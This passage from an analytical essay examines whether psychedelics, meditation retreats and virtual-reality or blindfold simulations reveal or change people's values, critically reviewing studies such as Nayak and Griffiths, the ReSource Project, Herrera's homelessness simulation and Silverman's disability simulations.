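Kähönen also makes a claim about which values are better. He thinks self-centred worries hide things of real worth, so a person free of them can see more accurately. This is plausible for someone brooding over an insult. But someone who pays very little attention to herself can also overlook things, such as her need for sleep or next month's rent. Kähönen accepts that self-regarding values have a place in life and that too much self-transcendence may be harmful. If so, people's perspective under the drug corrects one bias but may introduce another, and they need some other way to decide how much weight to give that perspective.

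He also suggests that the core values people reconnect with are often self-transcendent. That may be true of many people, but not every move towards generosity is a return to an earlier self. A salesman who had never cared about strangers and starts to care about them after taking LSD has changed, even if the change is good.

### The work afterwards

In his 2024 chapter, Kähönen argues that a psychedelic session seldom changes deep values by itself. He divides the process of change into an "epiphany", a powerful experience of something as valuable, and "aspiration", the long effort to live by that value. He takes the idea of aspiration from Agnes Callard but widens it to include people trying to live up to a value they have held for years.

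One of Kähönen's examples is Ben Goldsmith, a financier who became an environmental activist. Goldsmith said that a trip on ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from South America, left him with an enduring desire to devote his life to environmental causes. Another is Richard Alpert, a Harvard psychologist who gave up his academic career after many psychedelic experiences and became the spiritual teacher Ram Dass. Kähönen points out that both men already had interests and values when they took the drugs, and that the drugs could either strengthen the course they were on or redirect it. An epiphany may fade into a memory if the person does nothing about it.

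The London volunteers reported about as much change after a week as after 12 weeks, so a long effort seems to add little. However, they were describing how they felt they had changed, whereas Kähönen is mostly interested in how people live. A man can sincerely say after a week that he cares more about nature, but it will take him longer to learn the names of the birds, join a campaign and find a job that doesn't involve flying.

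That effort makes it harder to tell what effect the session had. Suppose the man is a committed campaigner two years later. He has spent many weekends outdoors with people who share his new interest, and their company and approval may have changed him at least as much as the drug did. The session may have revealed a mild love of nature that two years of campaigning turned into his main passion.

Some of the effort may also begin before the session. *Exploring self-reported health behavior change following naturalistic psychedelic use* found that people who had set a clear intention reported larger improvements in their habits afterwards. Someone who takes psilocybin to drink less already wants to drink less, so the drug can hardly have revealed or created that wish. The drug may have helped them act on the wish, or they may have been determined enough to succeed without it.

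### Believing that plants are conscious

Psychedelics may also change people's values by changing their beliefs. Suppose that after taking a psychedelic, Ruth comes to believe that trees can feel, and starts objecting when the council fells them. She may always have wanted to avoid hurting anything that can feel, in which case her basic preference is the same and only her belief about trees has changed. If trees can't feel, her wish to protect them depends at least partly on a mistake.

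People who say that a psychedelic changed their beliefs often report attributing consciousness to more things than they did before. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 such people online. Participants chose the experience that had changed their beliefs the most and rated their beliefs before it, after it and at the time of the survey. The share who agreed that plants can have conscious experiences rose from 26% to 61%. For man-made objects such as chairs it rose from 3% to 15%, and for the universe as a whole from 34% to 80%.

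These figures can't show how often psychedelics have this effect, because the researchers recruited only people who reported a change of belief. The participants were also recalling an experience from, on average, eight years earlier. Only 80% said that before the experience they would have agreed that they themselves were capable of conscious experience, compared with 97% afterwards. It is unlikely that a fifth of them had doubted this or been unsure of it. Perhaps "conscious" had come to mean something grander to them, or perhaps, looking back, they exaggerated how little they had understood. Either could have inflated the reported change for plants.

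Nayak and Griffiths point out that participants reported no comparable change in their beliefs about free will or in superstitions, such as the belief that black cats bring bad luck. They take this as a sign that participants weren't just reporting whatever change seemed to be expected of them. That is reasonable, but people may well expect a psychedelic to change their ideas about consciousness and not their ideas about black cats.

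Studies that follow people over time rely less on memory, but their results disagree. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, found a shift away from materialism, the view that everything is physical. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, describe the evidence as two longitudinal studies, one online and the other part of a placebo-controlled trial. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary, reports that a later longitudinal study by Nayak and others found little or no change in such beliefs, and contrasts this result with earlier surveys taken at a single time. That difference in study design can't fully explain the disagreement, because Timmermann and colleagues also followed people over time. Participants may have differed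 in their expectations or in the beliefs of people around them.

The direction of the change is also hard to explain. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposes an influential theory that psychedelics relax people's most general assumptions, making them easier to revise. If that were all that happened, people should become less sure of their views in general. But Timmermann and colleagues also saw signs that people had become more confident in some views, including panpsychism, the idea that mind is a basic feature of everything. Something besides relaxed assumptions must have made these views attractive.

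### Whether feeling certain is evidence

The new belief may be attractive partly because it feels like knowledge. One person interviewed by Metastasio and colleagues said that he now knew "there is a greater force that runs the universe". Researchers call this sense of having learned something true the noetic feeling. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Psychedelics and Consciousness* as the impression that an experience is extraordinarily real. A standard questionnaire on mystical experiences includes it.

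Outside psychedelic research, a sudden feeling of insight can be a sign that an idea is correct. *The Aha! Glow* reviews experiments with anagrams, magic tricks and other puzzles, in which solutions that came with an "Aha!" were more likely to be correct than those people worked out step by step. One explanation is that people unconsciously test ideas against what they already know, and get the feeling when an idea fits. But the paper also concludes that in open-ended creative tasks, the feeling biases people's judgement of how good their ideas are.

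How much the feeling counts depends on how often people also have it when they are wrong. Suppose 100 people leave a session believing that they have always wanted a quieter life, and 50 of them are right. Suppose the feeling of certainty comes to 90% of those who are right and 30% of those who are wrong. Then 60 people have it, and 45 of them, or 75%, are right. But if the drug produces the feeling in 80% of those who are wrong, 85 people have it, and the 45 who are right make up only 53% of them. The feeling would then tell them almost nothing. (These figures are invented, because nobody can easily find out who has always wanted a quieter life.)

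*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship*, a paper on how therapists should handle such revelations, gives a hypothetical example in which the belief is easier to check. A woman with a scar on her hand takes a psychedelic and becomes convinced that her late mother burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. But an old medical record might show that she fell against a stove. Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest accepting such experiences as "psychologically real", in the sense that they fill a gap in a person's understanding of herself. That may be a kind way for a therapist to respond, but it doesn't tell the woman whether her mother hurt her.

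How long a belief lasts doesn't settle the question either. Participants in the consciousness survey held their new beliefs as firmly when surveyed as they had soon after the experience, and Nayak and Griffiths say that this neither supports nor undermines the truth of those beliefs. Kähönen cites research suggesting that people may be especially reluctant to revise a belief that came with a noetic feeling. If so, they would keep it for years whether or not it was true.

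According to *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, Letheby regards mystical claims about the nature of reality as unwanted side effects, because they conflict with a scientific view of the world. Defenders of a more mystical approach take these claims more seriously. Letheby can still hold that people gain something when they grasp a familiar fact more vividly.

A person who suddenly feels, while on a psychedelic, that she has been unhappy at work for years can draw on her experience of those years. She has no comparable experience to draw on when she feels that the universe is conscious. Her certainty may therefore be better evidence about her job than about the universe, just as an "Aha!" is better evidence when someone knows a lot about the puzzle. But nobody has shown that drug-induced feelings work the same way, and vivid feelings can mislead people about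 themselves too. If psychedelics make almost anything seem more meaningful, they can make bad reasons feel as convincing as good ones.

### Changes people may not want

*Deconstructing Psychedelic Phenomenology* quotes a written account by someone who realised during a trip that much of their life had been a pursuit of the next high, whether from food, video games, sex or friends. The person then remembered being on a drug and decided not to worry too much about any of these thoughts. That was probably wise, because although the thought might have been right about video games, someone who kept believing it about friends could have lost a good deal.

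On average, people are reported to become kinder and less materialistic after taking psychedelics, but other outcomes are possible. Kähönen notes that the Manson Family, neo-Nazis and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, have all used psychedelics without any apparent weakening of their values. The drugs may even have strengthened those values, since they make people more suggestible. Their effect on a person's values may depend partly on the people around them. Most of us would not want to acquire such values, but the people who held them presumably did not object to having them.

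The studies above are poorly suited to finding regret. Metastasio and colleagues advertised for people with meaningful experiences, and someone who wishes she had never taken the drug may not volunteer for a long survey about it. The Life Changes Inventory measures how much people's concerns have changed, and a person could regret any of those changes. A small average fall in concern with worldly achievement could include some people who are relieved to have stopped chasing promotion and others who miss their old drive.

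People can also be harmed by a change without regretting it. A woman might give up medicine after a psychedelic session because she no longer sees the point of it. She isn't miserable about losing her career, because she has also lost the values that would have made her so. Her husband may regret the change, and she would have regretted it herself when she was a medical student. Her contentment is good for her, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to value medicine.

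### What people wanted before the drug

Researchers could learn more by looking for the preference before anyone takes the drug. Suppose that Ruth takes psilocybin and afterwards wants to spend less time at work and more with other people. If she already had this preference, other experiences might have revealed it too. Kähönen reports that people also become less materialistic after near-death experiences, and more generous after feeling awe or spending time in nature. This makes it less likely that the change is specific to the chemistry of one drug. But he also says that all these experiences draw people's attention away from themselves, so they may all be changing people in the same way. It would be more informative if Ruth reached the same conclusion without this shift in attention, such as by recording how she felt at the end of each day.

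If Ruth's preference lasts, it is at least more than an afterglow. The London trial followed people for 12 weeks, and some of the studies Kähönen reviewed found more altruism after 14 months. By then, however, Ruth might have new friends and a part-time job, which would help sustain the preference even if the drug had created it.

Ruth's earlier behaviour would tell us more, and researchers could easily collect evidence of it by asking participants about their values some weeks before the session and asking friends or colleagues how those participants spend their time. If Ruth had written in March that she envied people who went home at five, the drug probably didn't give her the wish. The London researchers had baseline scores for personality but not for the values in the inventory, so they couldn't compare people's new concerns with their old ones.

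Participants could also say in advance which changes they would welcome. Doctors already have reason to ask this when obtaining consent. Ruth might write that she would be glad to care less about promotion but would hate to lose interest in her choir. If she became indifferent to both, she could justify the first change by the standards she held before taking the drug. The second would be harder to justify, even if she no longer minded. She can't anticipate everything she might learn from the experience, but the drug can't have influenced what she wrote beforehand.

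## Meditation and virtual reality

On her silent retreat, Ruth sat still for several hours a day without taking any drug and tried to keep her attention on her breath. She came home wanting more time alone. Many meditators would say she had finally noticed reactions she had been having for years.

### Noticing a want

Poulin, Ministero and colleagues, in *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, describe mindfulness as monitoring one's thoughts, feelings and sensations from moment to moment without judging them. Suppose that on the third morning of a meditation retreat, Ruth remembers a party she has promised to go to, and her stomach tightens. At home she would have picked up her phone and missed the feeling, but in the meditation hall she has nothing else to do, so she notices it. She thinks of the party a dozen more times that week, and her stomach tightens nearly every time, but it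 doesn't when she thinks of walking by the canal on her own. By Friday she has good reason to believe that she would rather be alone than go to the party, though she would have denied it on Monday.

If parties had made Ruth tense for years, the retreat revealed an aversion she already had. But the retreat may have created the aversion, since three days of silence might make almost anyone dread a noisy room. Watching an urge without acting on it may also weaken it, so Ruth could lose a wish that was real when she arrived. And she has to interpret what she notices. Her stomach may tighten because she dislikes company, or because she owes one of the guests an apology.

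Retreats also teach values. A Buddhist teacher may explain in an evening talk that craving causes suffering and that everyone deserves compassion. If Ruth comes home wanting fewer possessions, she may have got the idea from the talk, and could have got it just as well from a book. She may have been right to accept it, but it would be misleading to say she discovered it by meditating.

To separate the two effects, researchers need some courses that train only attention and others that also teach people to care, but most courses do both. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) points out that many teachers of mindfulness-based stress reduction, a popular secular programme, instinctively add kindness to the attention exercises.

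### Nine months of training

Böckler and colleagues reported on the ReSource Project, which taught the skills separately. It followed 332 adults in Germany, aged 20 to 55, through three courses of three months each. In the "Presence" course, people practised attending to the present moment and to their bodies. In "Affect" they practised gratitude, compassion and accepting difficult emotions, and in "Perspective" they practised observing their own thoughts and seeing things from other people's points of view. Each course began with a three-day silent retreat and continued with weekly two-hour classes and daily practice, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a review of this research.

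Two groups of about 80 people took Presence first and then the other two courses in opposite orders. A third group took only Affect, and 90 people took the same tests without any training. The researchers tested how people behaved as well as asking them to describe themselves. In one test, they gave people €50 and asked how much of it they would donate to various charities. In another, a computer game, people could spend their limited supply of keys on clearing another player's path to a treasure. The researchers combined these results with others, including some hypothetical choices, into one score for altruistic behaviour. They also scored questionnaires on how helpful and caring people thought they were.

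The table gives the effect of each course compared with no training, in standard deviations.

| Course | Altruistic behaviour | Self-reported helpfulness and care |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (attention) | no significant effect | 0.27 |
| Affect (compassion) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Perspective (other people's views) | no significant effect | 0.36 |

Only the compassion course clearly made people behave more generously, and the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from that course would have had a larger rise in score than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58% of the time. Finding a clear effect for only one course doesn't prove that the courses differ, and one of the two groups that took all three showed no significant rise in altruistic behaviour over the nine months. The researchers matched the groups on age, income and other traits instead of relying on chance alone, and the untrained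 group attended no classes.

Böckler and colleagues see the results as evidence against some economists' view that generosity is a fixed preference. The compassion course aimed to make people care more, and it worked about equally well whether or not they had trained their attention first, so it probably strengthened their concern for others. But it could instead have helped people act on concern they already had, for instance by making them less afraid of other people's distress.

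The attention course is a better test of whether meditation reveals preferences. If most people had an unnoticed generous streak, the three-month course should have made them more generous on average, but the researchers found no clear sign of that. Still, by paying attention, one person might learn that she wants to give more and another that she gives only out of guilt. The average would then stay the same even though both had learned something.

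### Who stuffs more envelopes

An earlier paper by Poulin's group, *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), found differences of this kind. The researchers had 366 University at Buffalo students listen to a 15-minute recording. Half heard instructions to follow their breath, and the others heard instructions to let their minds wander, which the researchers also called meditation. All of them then read about a charity for poor and homeless people and received a letter, supposedly from the lab's director, inviting them to stuff envelopes for a fundraising appeal.

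The students had already answered questions about how far they saw their relationships and groups as part of who they were. Among those who saw themselves as closely tied to others, following the breath led to 17% more envelopes than mind-wandering did, while among the more independent students it led to 15% fewer. The researchers suggest that mindfulness makes people more aware of themselves, so they act on whichever social goals they have. *Higher mindfulness and lower self-absorption predict greater compassion within romantic relationships* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of work that mindfulness may bring people's behaviour closer to their priorities.

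That sounds like revealing a preference, or at least like helping someone act on one. But in a second study, with 325 students, the researchers first influenced the students' goals. Before the recording, each student read a short story about a trip to the city and clicked on all the pronouns, which were "I" and "my" in one version and "we" and "our" in the other. Following the breath cut the odds of volunteering by about a quarter among students who had read the "I" version, and raised them by 40% among those who had read the "we" version.

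Clicking on "we" doesn't give anyone a settled concern for others, so if this result is right, attention strengthens whatever is uppermost in a person's mind, including something an experimenter put there a few minutes earlier. On a retreat, that could be a remark the teacher made at breakfast. Ruth might observe her reactions accurately and still mistake a passing one for a lifelong preference.

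The evidence for this account is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers had collected the envelope data for another purpose and tested the idea afterwards. They also used a statistical model meant for totals that vary only modestly, but some students stuffed no envelopes and one stuffed 158, so the result is probably less certain than the analysis indicates. Poulin and colleagues found in a more recent study of 149 students that those who were more mindful in daily life stuffed more envelopes if they identified strongly with their groups or were low in individualism. That study was correlational, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance.

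Schindler and Pfattheicher (2021), in *When it really counts*, found no positive link between everyday mindfulness and generosity among 1,240 people, whether they measured donations or behaviour in a game played for money. This result is equally consistent with mindfulness making some people more helpful and others less, and with it having no effect on helping.

Teaching also seems to affect people differently. Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025), in *The Moderating Role of Personality*, studied two meditation-based courses. People high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, became more prosocial when their course included practices based on both ethics and wisdom. Such a course may do someone a lot of good, but we can't tell from it what she would have found by attention alone.

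### Better than the rest of the class

All three ReSource courses led people to describe themselves as more helpful and caring, even the attention course, which had no clear effect on their behaviour. People whose opinion of themselves rose more also did not tend to improve more in their behaviour (the correlation between the two changes was −0.02). Noise in the test scores could hide a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one.

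Meditators may have learned how a meditator is supposed to answer. They may also have come to think more highly of themselves. Psychologists have long found that people tend to overrate themselves at skills that matter to them, and meditation is a skill, so it may inflate the ego that many people expect it to quiet. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Jochen Gebauer and colleagues tested this in 2018. They questioned 93 German yoga students over 15 weeks, sometimes after a class and sometimes after at least a day without practice. After a class, the students had higher self-esteem and were more inclined to think they were better at yoga than their classmates. They also scored higher on "communal narcissism", an inflated idea of how much good one does in the world.

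The team then questioned 162 experienced meditators before or after a recorded meditation on directing kindness towards others. The meditators were happier afterwards and rated themselves as more self-accepting and purposeful, and these benefits went along with higher self-esteem. Critics have questioned how the team defined and measured a quiet ego. A good mood might also raise almost any self-rating for an hour or two. But *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* (2021), a replication with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in Canada, again found that people thought more highly of themselves after practising. It didn't clearly confirm the proposed explanation, that practising a skill makes it more central to a person's identity, but an analysis combining the old and new data did.

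Feeling good about oneself is mostly harmless, and Gebauer thinks it helps people keep practising. But it causes trouble when a person is trying to work out what she has learned about her own wants. Ruth may come home believing that she now sees herself more clearly than her friends see themselves, which would make her slow to ask whether she really disliked parties all along.

Studying people with years of practice doesn't make the question easier to answer. *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality* (2025) found that long-term meditators scored higher on prosocial behaviour than people who had never meditated, though not on empathy. Those who had practised for longer also scored higher. Meditation may have caused these differences, but kind people may also be more likely to take it up and stick with it.

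### A drug on the fourth day of a retreat

Friends can sometimes correct a flattering self-description. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues (2019) asked for friends' opinions in a trial with 39 experienced Buddhist meditators in Switzerland. The meditators spent five days on a silent Zen retreat, with a daily programme from six in the morning to nine at night. On the fourth day, 20 of them took about 22 mg of psilocybin and 19 took a placebo. Neither the meditators nor the staff were told who had taken which.

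Four months later, the meditators filled in a version of the Life Changes Inventory, the questionnaire that the London psilocybin trial used. Their average score for overall change was 0.75 after psilocybin and 0.19 after the placebo. The psilocybin group reported clearly larger gains in self-acceptance, appreciation of life, appreciation of death and the search for meaning. They also reported more concern for others and less for worldly achievement, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

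All but two of the meditators also named someone close to them whom they saw often, and these 37 people filled in the questionnaire about the meditator. Their answers showed a similar but weaker pattern, with clear differences only in self-acceptance and the search for meaning. This is useful evidence that the changes weren't only in how the meditators saw themselves. But these people had probably heard about the retreat from the meditators, most of whom could easily tell whether they had taken psilocybin. Of the 20 who took it, 19 had what the researchers counted as a strong mystical experience, compared with three of the 19 on placebo.

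Smigielski and colleagues think meditation enhances the drug's benefits. The overall score after psilocybin was higher than the 0.47 in the London trial, where people took 25 mg without a retreat, but the two trials recruited very different people. To find out what the retreat added, the researchers would have needed a third group of similar meditators who took psilocybin at home or in a clinic.

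The placebo group went through the silent retreat without the drug and reported little change, perhaps because its members had already been on many retreats. If long practice in attention reveals what people want, the meditators in both groups should have known their priorities unusually well, yet those who took psilocybin still reported large changes. The drug may have revealed something that attention had missed, or it may have given them new priorities. They may also have reported more change because they knew they had taken it.

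### Someone else's viewpoint

Unlike a retreat, virtual reality (VR) is supposed to let a person experience a few minutes of someone else's life. A headset replaces the room with a scene that shifts as she turns her head. If she looks down, she may see a different body that moves when she moves. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which light-skinned people showed less unconscious bias after having a dark-skinned virtual body. In others, people given the virtual body of a cow on its way to slaughter or a coral in an acidifying sea felt closer to nature, but the effect had faded a week later.

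Imagining such things without a headset takes effort, and someone who has never spoken to a homeless person may fill in the scene with stereotypes. A simulation supplies the details and can show everyone the same ones.

Virtual reality can't keep people in a situation for long, and very little is at stake. A woman who sleeps on a virtual bus isn't cold, nobody can rob her, and she can take off the headset at any time. She also doesn't have time to get used to her situation. Someone who has been homeless for a year has learned where to wash and whom to avoid, and may have given up hope of things that a newcomer still expects.

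Herrera and colleagues compared a VR simulation of becoming homeless with a written story that asked people to imagine it. They followed 117 people for eight weeks. Both groups reported similar empathy for homeless people, but the VR group had more positive attitudes that lasted longer, and more of them signed a petition supporting homeless people. In a second study, people who took a homeless person's perspective by any method reported more empathy than people who only read facts. Those who used VR were more likely to sign a petition for affordable housing than those who imagined the situation or saw it on an ordinary computer screen.

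In this study, people's behaviour differed but their reports about themselves didn't, the reverse of the ReSource Project's result. Signing takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of a new priority, but it does suggest that a questionnaire can miss a real effect as well as show a false one. Many of the people who signed had probably already thought that everyone should have a home. The simulation may have reminded them of it, much as a psychedelic session may remind a father that he cares about his daughter. It may also have taught them how easily someone can lose a home, and learning that fact would lead many people to sign without any change in what they value.

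Across studies, VR seems to affect people's feelings more reliably than their understanding. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis in which VR increased emotional empathy, roughly the sharing of another person's feelings, by 0.51 standard deviations. The average effect on cognitive empathy, or understanding what someone else thinks and feels, was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.79. VR might improve this understanding a good deal or make it somewhat worse. The review also reports that emotional empathy rises immediately and then returns to its starting level.

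These averages combine studies that may not measure the same thing. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy* mentions a review that found 43 definitions of empathy. What people learn may also apply only to the person whose experience they simulate. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had 180 people play games with a partner for apparently real stakes. Beforehand, some experienced a virtual day as that partner and others as someone else. The simulation made people more inclined to consider their partner's point of view only if they had experienced that partner's day.

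### Half an hour in a blindfold

A simulation can move people deeply and still mislead them. The clearest evidence comes from blindfolding, a much older technique than VR. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had sighted students do tasks blindfolded and then judge what blind people can do. According to Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind*, the students spent about half an hour pouring water into a glass, sorting coins and finding their way around the psychology building. Other students did the tasks with their eyes open, simulated a different impairment, or only watched or heard about the blindfold exercise.

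Fifty-two percent of the blindfolded students thought that the average blind person was less able than a sighted person to live independently in their own home, compared with 32% of the other students. The blindfolded students also had a lower opinion of how well blind people could work as chefs or teachers. They expected that if they went blind themselves, they would adapt more slowly and less fully than the other students expected to. A few said "thank God I'm not blind" as they took off the blindfold.

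They had learned that the first half-hour without sight is frightening and difficult, but they mistakenly treated it as typical of a blind person's life. Silverman points out that people who lose their sight learn new techniques, find support and turn their attention to parts of life that blindness doesn't affect. People born blind never go through the loss. In a survey of 500 blind adults that she cites, the average life satisfaction score was well above the middle of the scale.

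Suppose someone goes blind at 40 and lives to 80. She would rate her days at 30 out of 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 70 in each of the remaining 38. Her average over the 40 years is 68.5. A student who puts on a blindfold samples the first morning and gets something like 30. If he repeats the exercise ten times, he will become more confident in the 30, because every session starts from the beginning. (The ratings are invented, but any life that starts badly and improves would cause the same error.)

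A better simulation wouldn't easily solve this. A designer could copy the kitchen of a woman who has been blind for ten years, with every jar in its place and a raised label on each. The student still wouldn't know how to read the labels, because the simulation can't give him the years of practice that make the kitchen easy for her to use.

His reaction also depends on his present values. If the woman adjusted partly by losing interest in painting and coming to care about music, the student could correctly predict that he would be content after ten years and still hate the idea now. He would be in much the same position as someone considering Dracula's offer.

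Simulations can make people kinder while misinforming them. Silverman describes a 1972 experiment in which students who had spent 25 minutes in a wheelchair were still more willing to help a disabled person four months later. But she also describes a preschool aide who tried out a wheelchair to understand a boy with cerebral palsy, then began pushing him in his, although he had already shown he could manage by himself. The simulation may have strengthened her sincere wish to help, but it gave her a false idea of what help he needed. Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a Day*, likewise found that simulating disabilities made people feel more warmly towards disabled people without making them more positive about interacting with them.

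Such exercises don't have to mislead. In *Disability Simulations*, Silverman (2017) reports teaching therapy students to move from a chair into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand, using suitable aids. Afterwards, the students thought people with these disabilities were happier and healthier than the students had previously believed. She had no comparison group, and the students may have guessed what she hoped to find. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) describes earlier findings on whether simulations reduce prejudice as equivocal.

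A pleasant sample can mislead as easily as a frightening one. Ruth's retreat lasted a week, somebody else cooked, and she knew her friends would be there when she got home. Even if she is right that she enjoys a silent week, she may be wrong to think she would enjoy a silent winter. She would learn more about the winter from someone who has lived alone for years than from repeating the retreat.

### Wanting something besides an experience

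Even a perfect simulation may not give people everything they want. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are.

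Suppose Ruth wants friends who really care about her. Inside the machine, a happy evening with people who only seemed to care would feel the same as an evening with people who did. However long she stayed and however much she enjoyed it, the experience couldn't show her whether she wanted real friends or only the feeling of having them, because she would never know that anything was missing.

Suppose a woman puts on a headset and spends an hour talking to an old friend who has moved to Canada. She loves it. The next day she learns that her friend was busy and a computer program had imitated him. If she is upset, even though the hour was as pleasant as she remembers, she has some evidence that she wanted to talk to him and not just to feel as if she had. Her disappointment is itself an experience, so an experience can reveal a preference for something other than experience, but it does so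 here only because she learned what had really happened.

Her disappointment may instead come from anger at the trick or embarrassment that she fell for it. To separate these explanations, someone could tell her about the program in advance and let her choose between an hour with it and a crackly ten-minute call with her friend. If she chooses the call even though she expects to enjoy it less, she probably cares about reaching him.

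The same test applies to the people who signed Herrera's petitions. Suppose one of them could either sign or put the headset back on and watch a virtual homeless man move into a virtual flat. Watching might make her feel better than signing would. If she signs anyway, she wants a real person to have somewhere to live, and she can want that without meeting him or finding out whether he got a home.

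## Whether shared experience brings values together

In Herrera's study, more people signed petitions to help the homeless after a virtual reality simulation. But people can all become more supportive of helping the homeless and still disagree with each other as much as before, so this result doesn't show that the simulation brought their values together.

Suppose four friends rate how much worldly success matters to them, from 0 to 10, before and after a week-long retreat. The table shows two possible results.

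| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| After, if everyone shifts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2.2 |
| After, if they converge | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 |

Values converge when their spread falls, whatever happens to the average. The standard deviation measures this spread, and is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the friends all come to care a little less about success, Ann and Dev are still six points apart. If the friends converge instead, they nearly agree, and the average stays at 5.

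Studies of drugs and retreats mostly report average changes, which can't show whether people's values became more alike. Self-transcendent values rose after psilocybin, for example, but people could have remained as far apart as before.

The spread can fall even when people's values haven't moved closer together. If each friend's rating dropped by five points, Ann and Ben would reach the bottom of the scale and the four ratings would be 0, 0, 1 and 3. The friends would seem closer partly because the form has no negative numbers. The spread would also fall if nobody changed their mind but Ann and Dev didn't answer the second questionnaire, because only Ben's 4 and Carla's 6 would remain.

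### Why people come to agree

Suppose the friends do end up at 4, 5, 5 and 6. They may have learned the same fact. Perhaps each read old diaries that week and found that a promotion had made them happy for about a month. Dev had expected more from success than that, and Ann had expected less.

But the friends may also have listened to the same persuasive teacher on the first evening. Tufano's vinegar bidders moved closer together after seeing the same prices, although the prices gave no information about the taste. Or the friends may have taken turns saying what they had learned, and Dev, who spoke last, may not have wanted to sound shallow. People who choose to go on a retreat together may also already be unusually alike, and anyone who hates it can go home early.

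Learning about oneself can also increase disagreement. A hundred people with Ruth's doubts about solitude would agree on 40 beforehand, then split between 70 and 10 once they had learned their tastes. In the fruit experiment, learning could instead reduce disagreement, because players who had guessed differently about equally valuable fruits agreed once they had tried them. Learning one's own tastes brings people together if they had similar tastes but had misjudged them in different ways.

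### The dispute over a common core

Some philosophers think that people's deepest experiences are much more alike than their religions are. In *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960), Walter Stace compared the writings of mystics from several traditions and argued that the mystics had the same core experience but interpreted it through different doctrines. *Chaplains in Psychedelic Assisted Therapy* (2026) lists the features he described, including a sense of unity and sacredness, a feeling of having learned something, and the loss of the ordinary sense of time and space.

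Steven Katz argued in 1978 that a mystic's beliefs and training shape the experience itself as well as the later description. A Jewish mystic may spend decades trying to come close to a God who remains distinct from him, while a Hindu mystic may try to realise that her self and ultimate reality are one. Katz thought such people have different experiences.

Stace thought that love and sympathy could arise from feeling that the boundaries between people had dissolved. If so, mystics from different traditions should come to care about similar things. If Katz is right, they are more likely to become attached to what their own traditions already taught them to seek. Neither prediction is certain, because people can draw different conclusions from the same experience. After feeling the boundaries between people dissolve, one person might give away her savings, while another might decide that poverty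 is an illusion.

Researchers usually measure mystical experience with questionnaires that draw heavily on Stace's side of the argument. *Secular Mysticism* (2026) traces them to the Good Friday Experiment of 1962. Walter Pahnke gave twenty Protestant divinity students psilocybin or a placebo while they listened to a sermon in a Boston chapel. His study led to a questionnaire with categories similar to those of Stace and the psychologist William James, and clinical trials still use versions of it. If a questionnaire measures unity and timelessness, a Christian who felt the presence of Jesus and a Buddhist who felt there was no self might get the same score.

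*Synthesizing Satori* (Christ, 2023) compares descriptions of psychedelic states with descriptions of states reached through Zen practice. Christ found some similarities but much more evidence that the states differ substantially, though the thesis cautions that the data are limited. This counts somewhat against a common core to the two kinds of experience. It doesn't show that Zen and psychedelics lead people to different values, since two different experiences could both make someone less afraid of dying.

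### Nearly dying and taking a drug

Sweeney, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences in changing attitudes*, looked for such similarities in an online survey. They questioned 2,259 people about a psychedelic experience and 933 people about a near-death or other unusual experience without drugs. The circumstances differed greatly, with 47% of the non-drug group saying their lives had been in danger at the time, compared with 3% of the psychedelic group.

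Even so, 88% of the non-drug group and 89% of the psychedelic group said the experience had made them less afraid of death. Both groups also reported similar changes in their sense of purpose, how meaningful their lives seemed and how spiritual they were. On a scale from −3 to +3, these changes all averaged about 2.

These answers are weak evidence of whether people came to value the same things. A 2 for "life's purpose" means a fairly large change that the person considers desirable. A banker who became a nun and a monk who left his monastery to start a business could both give that answer.

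The groups differed more on some specific questions. Agreement with statements such as "I look forward to life after death" rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale in the non-drug group, but by 0.57 in the psychedelic group. The non-drug group also became slightly more inclined to see death as an escape from life's burdens, while the psychedelic group became slightly less so. People in both groups had lost some of their fear of death, but perhaps partly for different reasons.

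The similarity may also come partly from how the survey selected people. It accepted only those whose experience had "fundamentally altered" their beliefs about death, which excluded people who had nearly died or taken LSD but whose views of death had changed little. Sweeney and colleagues advertised partly on websites about near-death experiences and drugs, whose readers may have learned to describe their experiences in similar ways. Of the 15,956 people who started the survey, only 3,192 were in the final sample. Participants were also relying on old memories, since the non-drug experiences had happened about 23 years earlier on average and the psychedelic ones about seven.

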